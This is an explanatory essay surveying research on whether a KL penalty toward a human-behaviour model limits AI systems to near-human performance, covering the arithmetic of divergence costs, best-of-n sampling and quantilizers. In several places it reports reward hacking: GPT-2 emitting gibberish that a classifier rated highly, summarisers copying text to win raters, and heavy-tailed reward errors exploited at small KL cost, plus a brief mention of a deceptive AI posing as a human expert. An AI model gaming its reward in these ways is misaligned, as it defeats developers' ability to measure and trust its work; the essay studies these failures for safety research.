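# Does a KL penalty toward a model of human behaviour cap AI performance near human level?

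## What the KL penalty does, and why it might hold a system near human level

A KL penalty lowers an AI system's reward during training in proportion to how far its behaviour has moved from that of another model. KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, the statisticians who introduced this measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Usually the other model has learned to predict what people write or, in games, which moves they play. This raises the question of whether a system that has to stay close to a model of human behaviour can become much better than humans at anything.

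### From predicting text to earning reward

Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from his course on training language models, defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to text. Given the tokens (chunks of words) so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and repeating this step produces a whole answer. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a human prior, which is a model trained to predict human text or human moves. This training favours accuracy about the world only so far as it helps prediction, so where people often get a sum wrong, a good predictor gets it wrong about as often.

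In the second stage, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage the model is usually called a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible output or action in each situation. The reward may come from a learned judge, a second model trained on human comparisons between answers. It may also be a verifiable reward, which comes from a checker such as a test suite or a known answer. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the mathematics of the KL penalty is the same in both cases.

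Training a model on a reward without any restraint can go wrong quickly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from novels, using a classifier to reward text that sounded positive. When they left out the KL penalty, the model continued quite different passages with the same string of fragments ending in "easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness only produced other gibberish with about the same score. The publisher Manning's outline of the chapter on this subject in Lambert's textbook lists similar symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and stray special characters.

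Learned judges also fail in a more gradual way, which is harder to notice than gibberish. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same judge with stronger and weaker KL penalties, and had people rate the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, human ratings fell below the judge's predictions, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries that the judge scored lower. The KL term keeps the policy near the kind of text the judge was trained on.

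Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that some restraint would be needed even if the reward were flawless. If one output has the highest reward, the best policy without a penalty produces that output every time and loses the variety of the original model.

The penalty preserves fluency much better than it preserves content. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text in readable English, whatever the prompt.

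### Measuring the distance in nats

A training run measures the KL penalty against a reference policy. In the GPT-2 experiments, this was a human prior with further training on novels, slightly sharpened to make likely words even likelier. In the summarisation work, it was a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. Other developers use references that have already been through reward training, so the penalty no longer measures distance from human behaviour.

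Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives to output y, and π₀(y) for the probability under the reference. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the reference model gets a question right one time in ten and the trained policy gets it right one time in two. If we classify answers only as right or wrong, the divergence is ½·ln(0.5/0.1) + ½·ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. For a policy that always gets the question right, it is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. In general, making an outcome certain when it had probability p under the reference gives a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that developers estimate the divergence for a real model by sampling answers from the policy, scoring the same tokens under both models, and taking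 the difference of the log-probabilities.

The order of the two policies matters because KL divergence is averaged over the trained policy's outputs. Raising an output's probability from one in a million under the reference to one in ten adds about 1.06 nats. Deleting an output that the reference produces one time in ten adds only 0.11 nats, although about the same amount of probability has moved. The penalty is therefore small for giving up a human habit and large for taking up something people almost never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, see this as a safety benefit, because a very bad outcome that is unlikely under the reference stays very unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a very good outcome that is unlikely under the reference also stays very unlikely.

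The sequence KL, measured over a whole answer or game, equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step. Suppose a policy always takes an option to which the reference gives probability one half, at each of ten steps. Each step adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The sequence KL is 6.93 nats, or ln 1,024, because the reference has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking all ten options. A policy that matches the reference at nine steps, but at the other always takes an option to which the reference gives probability 1 in 1,000, has nearly the same sequence KL, 6.91 nats. A small average KL per step can therefore include a very large departure from the reference at a single step.

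Published KL figures also need to be read with care, because a penalty that looks small per token can be large over a whole continuation. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens. Ten nats is only about 0.4 nats per token, but over the whole continuation it is enough for a system to always produce something that the reference model would write once in 22,000 attempts.

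### What the penalised objective produces

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the objective in its standard form. For each prompt, training seeks the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

π_opt(y) = π₀(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z.

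R(y) is the reward of output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each output's probability under the reference by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, β sets how much reward justifies a given departure from the prior.

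The result depends sharply on β. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reference model succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

| β | Factor on each success | Success rate of the best policy | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.008 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.43 nats |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 6.91 nats |

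Success becomes as likely as failure when β is about 0.145, where the reward for succeeding equals β times 6.91 nats, the lowest KL divergence possible for a policy that always succeeds. As β falls further, the policy approaches the filtered model, which has that minimum divergence. The filtered model is the reference conditioned on success, with every failure removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. The relative probabilities of equally rewarded successes don't change, so if the reference reached the right answer by a familiar route a hundred times as often as by a strange one, the optimised policy does too, unless the strange route earns more reward.

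The formula also rules out any output that has probability zero under the reference, because multiplying zero by any factor, however large, still gives zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point in terms of the penalty, which is infinite for any policy that gives such an output a nonzero probability. However, language models normally compute token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. For them, the prohibition applies only where a developer cuts off unlikely tokens outright. Elsewhere, the obstacle is that a probability may be extremely small.

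Real training can fall short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward in their sentiment task and found that their model was still significantly below it after two million practice continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap.

Moving the reference changes the result more than any of this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a scheme that trains in rounds, measuring each round's penalty from the previous round's policy, and reports that this effectively weakens the restraint. In the ideal case, the formula multiplies in another factor of exp(R/β) each round, so n rounds with the same reward are equivalent to one round at β/n. One round at β = 0.5 has little effect in the table, but ten such rounds give the same result as one round at β = 0.05, which is almost certain success.

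### A penalty and a budget

Since only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A KL penalty thus sets a price on divergence and leaves the quantity open, and a large enough reward will outweigh it. A KL budget is a hard limit on the sequence KL. In the example above, a budget of 3 nats holds the success rate to about 53% however large the reward for success may be. (A related device is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution.)

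Penalties and budgets are often mixed in practice. Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed in some experiments. In others, they used a controller that compared the measured KL with a target and moved β up or down by at most 2% per update, which works as a soft budget. Stopping a run once it reaches a chosen KL also imposes a budget. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping this way, because at the same KL they yield more of the judge's reward but no more of the quality that the judge was supposed to measure. Cohen and colleagues analyse a budget over an agent's whole lifetime, which is far stricter than a penalty on each separate answer. An argument that a budget caps performance does not automatically carry over to a penalty.

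### What counts as superhuman

The word "superhuman" covers at least three standards, and the KL penalty bears on them differently.

The lowest standard is to do better than a typical person. Systems trained with a KL penalty met it early, at least by one measure. In the summarisation work of 2020, labelers preferred the largest penalised model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. But such preferences are weak evidence of skill. A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues built a summariser that beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts in 96% of comparisons while copying whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. They suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

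A higher standard is to outperform the best person in the data, as when a chess program trained on amateur games beats every amateur whose games it saw. Staying close to human behaviour looks like an obstacle to this because the program has no single player to imitate, but the standard concerns results over a whole game or task and doesn't determine how unusual any individual step has to be.

The most demanding standard is behaviour beyond anything people would produce at a feasible rate, which depends on probability rather than rank. If a proof has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ under a human prior, nobody will find it by drawing samples, and making it certain takes 46 nats of KL divergence. An output can be better than anything in the data and still turn up in a few thousand samples, so it can meet one of the two higher standards without meeting the other.

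### The ceiling claim

The simplest version of the argument is that a system that earns reward but is penalised for every departure from a model of human behaviour will keep behaving much as humans do, and so will perform about as well as they do. That would reassure people worried about extreme strategies, but it would also give developers who want superhuman research or engineering a reason to remove the penalty.

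Cohen and colleagues come close to claiming that a KL penalty toward a model of human behaviour caps performance near human level when they write that this approach "limits the upside of RL" because it gives up optimal policies. That is a weaker claim, since a policy can be far from optimal and still far better than any human. They also prove that, under an idealised model of human behaviour, near-optimal policies can have a KL divergence of a modest number of nats from that model.

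The claim depends on three questions. The first is whether there is a strict cap. A human prior might give superhuman behaviour zero or negligible probability, or a model that has learned from millions of people might contain many abilities that no single person has. If there is no strict cap, the second question is how many nats separate ordinary human performance from each of the three standards, and whether that number grows with the length of the task. The third is whether developers can accept the penalty. A divergence of 7 or 46 nats may be trivial or prohibitive depending on β, the size of the reward, and what a competitor gains by training without the penalty, as Lambert notes several developers now do.

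## How many nats a superhuman result costs

The KL divergence needed to achieve a result depends on how often the reference policy already produces it. Given that probability, one short formula gives the minimum divergence in nats, and another gives the success rate that training should reach at each penalty strength β.

### The minimum cost of a success rate

Suppose the reference policy succeeds at a task with probability p, and developers want a policy that succeeds with probability q. Many policies have that success rate, and their KL divergences differ. To find the smallest, sort the outputs into successes and failures. Part of the divergence depends only on the two success rates:

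q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The remainder measures how much the policy has rearranged probability among the successes and among the failures. It is never negative and is zero when the policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities within each group. The expression above is therefore the minimum KL divergence needed to raise the success rate from p to q. Dymetman (2026) derives the same expression for rewards of 0 or 1 in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and calls it the divergence cost.

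When q is 1, the expression reduces to ln(1/p), the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference. For any other policy that always succeeds, the divergence from the reference is ln(1/p) plus the policy's divergence from the filtered model. For example, a policy that always repeats one answer, which makes up a thousandth of the reference's successes, adds 6.9 nats.

Succeeding occasionally requires much less KL divergence than succeeding every time. If the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, succeeding every time requires 13.8 nats and succeeding half the time requires 6.2. A single nat is enough for a success rate of about 9.5%, which is 95,000 times the reference's rate, so a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that rare results stay rare.

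The probability p is a probability under the model, and the model can be worse than the people it imitates. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. When it tries to imitate a human solver, it almost never completes the puzzle. If people solve 90% of the puzzles and the imitation solves one in a billion, just matching the human success rate takes about 18 nats of KL divergence, because the imitation is so poor.

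### What a given penalty allows

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the best policy multiplies the probability of every success by exp(1/β) relative to every failure. This multiplies the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by exactly exp(1/β).

If the reference produces a result once in a million attempts, the factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1 raises the success rate to about 2%. At β = 0.04, the factor is 72 billion and success is nearly certain. For results of different rarity, the table gives the penalty strengths at which the best policy succeeds 50% and 99% of the time.

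| Chance of success under the reference | KL for certain success | β for 50% success | β for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 0.455 | 0.147 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.145 | 0.087 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 46.1 nats | 0.022 | 0.020 |

To make a result 99% reliable, β has to fall to 0.087 if the result has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and to 0.020 if it is 10¹⁷ times rarer, with a chance of 1 in 10²⁰. So in principle, a penalty weak enough for ordinary difficult tasks only has to be made about four times weaker to allow results that no person would produce. This assumes that training finds the best policy, which is a strong assumption when successes are so rare.

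It also assumes that failure earns nothing. Often the alternative to a brilliant answer is a good one, and then only the difference in their rewards favours the brilliant one. Suppose a good answer earns 0.9, a brilliant answer earns 1, and the reference model produces a million good answers for every brilliant one. At β = 0.04, the extra 0.1 of reward makes brilliant answers only about 12 times more common relative to good ones, so they remain extremely rare. If good answers had earned 0, the same penalty would have left brilliant answers nearly certain. A KL penalty can therefore hold a system near human level when the scoring rule barely distinguishes excellent work from competent work.

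The same β can also have very different effects on different models. In one of Dymetman's examples, reaching a 90% success rate takes β = 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and β = 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target success rate and work out β from it, which requires an estimate of how often the reference model succeeds.

### The limit of a very small penalty

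Dymetman proves that the best policy for a 0/1 reward approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero, both in the probability of each output and in the distribution as a whole. The KL divergence of the filtered model from the best policy also goes to zero.

In the opposite direction, the divergence is infinite for every positive β, because the best policy always gives some probability to failures, which the filtered model gives a probability of exactly zero. An ordinary language model's KL divergence from the filtered model is likewise infinite throughout training, so developers can't train the model by minimising it.

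Without a penalty, every policy that always succeeds has the same reward, including one that gives the same answer every time. A tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model. This holds for a search over all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them. If the filtered model isn't among them, a small β can push training towards a few easily learned successes.

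Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet. A checker accepts the nine sequences whose first and last symbols match, which the reference model produces about 35% of the time. The trained policy could choose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it could not directly match the last symbol to the first. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to only one of those three.

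Dymetman presents the extension to large models as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee. If the prediction holds, training will often use more nats than the minimum, because a collapsed policy drops the reference's other successes as well as its failures, which adds to the KL divergence.

### Drawing many samples and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. To find its cost, rank each output by the fraction u of the reference's outputs that score below it. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, without ties, the probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which works out as

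ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 12.8 nats for a million.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula, which several research groups had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, the reference has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, as with long passages of text.

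They also show that the best of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Without ties, the win rate equals this limit, so ten draws win about 91% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.4 nats. Regularly beating the reference's typical output therefore requires only a small KL divergence. If the reference is a good model of people in general, the same is true of regularly beating a typical person.

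For a 0/1 reward, best-of-n has the lowest KL divergence possible for its success rate, provided that it chooses at random among tied outputs. It then leaves the relative probabilities of the successes unchanged, as the filtered model does. But it needs many samples when success is rare. If the chance of success is one in a million, a thousand draws raise it to only 0.1%, and a million draws raise it to 63%, with a KL divergence of about 8.1 nats.

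### Scores with light tails

Many tasks have a graded score, and then it makes sense to ask how far a given number of nats can raise the average. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, answers this for rewards with light tails, meaning that extreme scores are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. If σ measures the spread of the reference's scores, then for any policy

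gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2·KL).

The proof uses the fact that, for every positive t, the gain multiplied by t is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the reference's average of exp(t × (score − mean score)). For light tails, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that minimizes the bound gives the square-root formula.

For normally distributed scores, σ is the standard deviation, and the best policy attains the bound. Raising the average by k standard deviations therefore takes k²/2 nats, which is 4.5 nats for three standard deviations and 12.5 for five. The reference scores at least five standard deviations above its average about once in 3.5 million attempts. A policy can average five standard deviations above the reference's average with 12.5 nats, but exceeding that level every time requires about 15.

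Mroueh emphasises that no training algorithm can break this bound, because it depends only on how the reference's scores are distributed. But a reference whose scores have twice the spread can allow twice the gain for the same number of nats. A human prior that covers both novices and experts may therefore be a better starting point for high scores than one that covers only average work, even if the two have the same mean score. Somewhat heavier tails also raise the bound, by adding a term proportional to the KL divergence.

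*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bound with an exact formula for the best penalised policy. That policy's gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences from the policy to the reference and from the reference to the policy. The square-root formula still holds as an upper bound for light-tailed rewards, and it matches the exact formula for normally distributed scores, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their result disproves the square-root scaling reported in earlier work.

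The exact formula can also be rewritten to let developers estimate the best attainable gain before any training, by scoring samples from the reference. This should work well for modest improvements, but a few thousand samples will usually miss a one-in-a-million result, however high its reward. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short, so trained models may need more nats than calculated here.

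### Why heavy tails break the bound

If a reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential, limiting the KL divergence does not limit the average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence at the same time.

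Their construction makes enormous scores slightly more common. Suppose the reference has a 1 in t² chance of scoring above t, for every t above 1, which gives an average score of 2. If a policy scores above a million once in 100,000 attempts, where the reference does so once in a trillion, the average rises to about 22 and the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. A higher threshold, reached less often, gives the same average with an even smaller divergence. The construction fails for light tails because the reference's probability of passing the threshold falls so quickly as the threshold rises that the logarithm in the KL divergence outweighs the rarity of the event.

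A policy like this behaves almost exactly like the reference on nearly every attempt. Whether its high average counts as superhuman performance depends on what produces the rare high scores. If they reflect real breakthroughs, a few of them could be worth more than a lot of ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on scores caused by errors in the reward. When those errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, average reward can grow without limit while true quality stays no better than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

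Evidence from two open reward models suggests that this loophole was closed in both. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each reward model, and 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model with the larger one. The scores on the chat model's text looked roughly normal, although the larger reward model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 rules out the loophole entirely, because no score can be extreme.

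In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) find a finite bound for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards by replacing KL with Rényi divergence. Rényi divergences of order greater than 1 penalise large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL does. For the same rewards, they show that the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails and below 1 for heavy ones. The gain is limited because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was.

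### How the cost grows with length

A longer task doesn't necessarily require more nats. A policy whose every run is among the best 1% of the reference's runs requires ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. Making a choice from the best 1% at each of 100 independent steps, which the reference would do once in 10²⁰⁰ runs, requires 4.6 nats per step, or 460 in total.

The gap is so large because the two policies perform at very different levels. Suppose the result is the sum of the 100 steps' scores, which are independent and normally distributed. To raise the total by three of its standard deviations, a policy needs to improve the average step by only 0.3 of a step's standard deviation. This requires 0.045 nats per step, or 4.5 nats altogether. Improving every step by three standard deviations requires 450 nats, but it puts the total 30 standard deviations above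 average. An exceptional result can therefore consist of steps that each look ordinary.

Avoiding mistakes can take even fewer nats. If the reference gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes 1,000 steps without an error in about 37% of runs, and making every run flawless takes only 1 nat. At 99% accuracy per step, about 1 run in 23,000 is flawless, and making every run flawless takes 10 nats. At 90%, it takes 105 nats. People rarely get through a thousand steps of careful work without a slip, so a system could use few nats to become more reliable than they are, without doing anything unfamiliar.

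These sums treat the steps as independent. If an early step changes what is likely to follow under the reference model, the later steps may add few nats. Cohen and colleagues' modest bound relies on a one-time increase in KL divergence of this kind.

Task length also affects KL penalties and KL budgets differently. If every step earns its own reward, a penalty sets the same trade-off at each step, however long the task is. If the only reward is 1 at the end, a policy with a KL divergence of 460 nats from the human model is worth training only when β is below about 0.002. A fixed budget for a whole lifetime allows less improvement per step as the lifetime grows. If scores are normally distributed, 10 nats can raise the total score by about 4.5 of its standard deviations at any length. Spread evenly over 100 steps, that raises each step's score by 0.45 of that step's standard deviation, but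 over 10,000 steps by only 0.045.

### Quantilizers and their guarantee

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few outputs become vastly more likely. A quantilizer limits that increase for every output. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it accidentally causes a crash.

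A quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution, in proportion to the original probabilities. It is the filtered model with success defined as being in that fraction, so its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is ln(1/f).

No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If harm is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most 1/f times its level under that distribution. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. Suppose the trusted distribution leads to a disaster once in ten million attempts. For a quantilizer that uses the best 1% of actions, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000 per attempt. A one-in-a-million result requires f to be one in a million, which raises the limit to one in ten.

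That limit describes the worst case, in which the harmful actions all have high scores. If harm is unrelated to the score, selecting for high scores doesn't increase harm. A KL budget gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer. The best-1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but a different policy with the same divergence could cause the disaster about 32% of the time. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* relates the two approaches by treating the quantilizer as the extreme case of a Rényi penalty, where only the largest increase in probability counts.

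Quantilizing also works for decisions with many steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with finitely many states.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers the natural candidate, a generative model of human behaviour. A single sample from such a model is about as capable as a random person. Searching further into its unlikely outputs might find an exceptional biologist on their best day, but it might also find a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. One reader replied that an unsafe training distribution is a more serious problem than the statistical effect of filtering. Another pointed out that the guarantee requires a bound on hidden harm, and Jermyn doubted that any useful bound exists.

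### The computing cost

Jermyn also argues that quantilizing uses computing power poorly. The obvious method needs about 1/f samples to find an output in the best fraction f, but gains only log(1/f) nats of selection. A one-in-a-million output takes around a million samples for 13.8 nats, and each further nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing probably can't compete with larger models and longer training.

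This is a strong objection to searching afresh for every answer. But as a reader replied to Jermyn, developers could train a student model on the filtered outputs, which moves the search into training. Collecting 10,000 one-in-a-million successes would take about ten billion samples. If the student learned to produce such results directly, it would save that many samples after about 10,000 uses, leaving aside the compute needed to train it. This kind of training also avoids the infinite divergence that Dymetman identified, because it uses the filtered model's divergence from the student, which is finite. Beirami and colleagues cite several projects that train models to reproduce best-of-n in this way.

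Training in stages can greatly reduce the number of samples needed even further. Suppose a graded score identifies the best tenth of outputs, and developers train a new model on those before filtering again. Six perfect rounds would reach the best millionth of the original distribution. Each round needs about ten samples for every output it keeps, so the total is about 60 per training example instead of a million. The divergence from the original model is still 13.8 nats. Training in stages doesn't help with a pass-or-fail reward, because the first success still takes about a million attempts on average. A shortage of successes can then stop training long before the KL penalty does.

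Another reader suggested to Jermyn a similar scheme, in which a generative model keeps learning from its own outputs while the standard for a good result gradually rises. Jermyn thought this might be better than asking for a superhuman model directly, but doubted that gradual progress would rule out a dangerous one. The quantilizer's guarantee gives no extra protection, because each of the six rounds can increase expected harm tenfold, so the limit after all six is still a million times the original level.

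## Whether a model of human text stops at human level

A model of human text learns from everyone who wrote that text, including experts. It also has to predict what people would do in situations where nobody has yet seen them act. Both are reasons to doubt the ceiling claim's assumption that a human prior, because it models humans, should behave like a human and almost never produce superhuman results.

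### Choosing one author among many

When a language model starts a document, it has little evidence about who the author is, so its predictions are roughly an average of what different authors would write, weighted by how common they are. Suppose an expert writes one in a thousand documents on some subject. The model then gives any document at least a thousandth of the probability that the expert would give it. A policy that always writes as the expert does therefore has a KL divergence from the model of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, for the whole document, whatever its length.

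Document length has little effect on the total KL divergence because most of it comes from the first few words. Suppose the expert is twice as likely as anyone else to write each word. The first word adds 0.69 nats, but it is also evidence about the author, so the model's later predictions move towards the expert's. After ten words, the total is 6.2 nats and the model gives about even odds that an expert is writing. The next ten words add 0.7 nats, and all the words after that add 0.001 nats combined. If the model's predictions didn't adjust to this evidence, the total for a 5,000-word document would reach about 3,500 nats.

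By the same reasoning, imitating the best of eight billion equally common authors requires a KL divergence of at most 22.8 nats from the reference. A prompt can reduce this further, because the KL penalty compares the policy and the reference on the same prompt. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests telling the model that the author is a good and extremely capable person, which should bring out top-end human performance but also raises the odds of a bad outcome.

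The figure of 6.9 nats holds only if the model can write what the expert would write. A network that has learned the expert's vocabulary but not the reasoning will give the expert's conclusions a much lower probability, as with the imitation Sudoku player. A real network also doesn't keep an explicit list of authors, although its predictions have to shift with the evidence in a similar way to be accurate. Choosing an author only produces that author's usual work. If the expert does something brilliant in one document out of a hundred, always writing at that level adds another 4.6 nats to the KL divergence.

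### Predicting people can take more skill than they have

The model may also learn to do things that none of the people who wrote its training text can. Yudkowsky (2023), a co-founder of MIRI, argues for this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a post about the family of language models behind ChatGPT. He thinks predicting internet text can take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it has, because a text can be much easier to write than to predict. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by its factors, but predicting the factors from the product requires factorising it. A scientific paper reports experimental results that the researchers may have been unable to foresee. And people spend hours or days on text that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

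Some readers accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion but not his claim that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". One objected that being human is also a task that more intelligent people do better, so it doesn't stop at human intelligence either. Defenders of the post replied that Yudkowsky was arguing only that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. The criticism doesn't refute that point, but an incentive to improve doesn't guarantee that a particular network will, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPTs obviously won't factorise large numbers.

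A KL penalty depends on how likely the model is to produce an output, which can differ from what the model is able to work out. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes. She may make far fewer mistakes than the person she plays, but in character she makes the same ones. A language model could likewise have superhuman abilities and still give human errors their usual probability. Removing those errors would then take as many nats of KL divergence as it would for a model without those abilities, although the training might be easier.

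The exceptions are texts in which facts, rather than someone's judgement, determine the next words. In a list of products and their prime factors, for example, a strong enough predictor would assign the correct factors a high probability. A policy that always gave the correct factors would then have almost no KL divergence from the predictor.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, derives five mechanisms from a simple model in which people and computers answer questions. The mechanisms require very different amounts of KL divergence, measured in nats, from the model of human behaviour.

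One way a model of human text can outperform people is by removing the noise in their answers. People give different answers to the same question, and a computer that always gives the average answer makes smaller errors than the average person. Ordinary sampling from a language model doesn't have this advantage, because it reproduces the disagreement. If 40% of people give the right answer and the others scatter across many wrong ones, the model is right about 40% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would be right every time, with a KL divergence of 0.9 nats from the model.

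A model of human text answers a question like the people who write about that subject. People mostly write about what they know, so the model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, but it also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. Cunningham expects imitation to do worse than the average person on subjects where the people who write the most are the least accurate.

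A model may also interpolate, combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. Cunningham had not found a clear example when he wrote. He suggests that GPT-3 can answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker can. This is an inference, not a test result, based on GPT-3 handling the language fairly well even though Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text.

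The fourth mechanism is that a computer may start from different assumptions about which patterns are likely. Research going back to the 1950s found that simple linear formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few cues. Cunningham imagines a language model that learns from astronomical records containing a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. The model should give the astronomers' answer if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but it might give the true position if prompted with the opening words of an observation record for that date. If so, stating the true position could add many nats to the KL penalty after the first prompt and almost none after the second. How developers word a task can therefore matter as much as the strength of the penalty.

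The last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise good work that they could not produce, and training on their ratings uses that ability. This requires a reward as well as imitation, so the policy has to move away from the human prior. Cunningham gives the 2020 summarisation work as an example, though he notes that the people who wrote the summaries may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted.

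Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman accuracy. A model's error can be smaller than that of the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best individual, or the best person on each question. He thinks imitation can easily reach the first three by reducing noise and combining specialists' knowledge. He found little evidence of the fourth, partly because many benchmarks treat human answers as correct, so a model with better answers would lose marks. Games don't have this problem because their rules decide who wins.

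### When better imitation narrows the prior

A good argument on the other side is that the penalty for improving on a person grows as the model of that person becomes more accurate. A very accurate model assigns almost all its probability to what the person will actually do. Suppose an engineer always chooses a familiar design and never thinks of a better one. A crude model of the engineer might give the better design a 5% chance, so always choosing it would mean a KL divergence of 3.0 nats. A more accurate model might give it a chance of one in a million, which raises the divergence to 13.8 nats.

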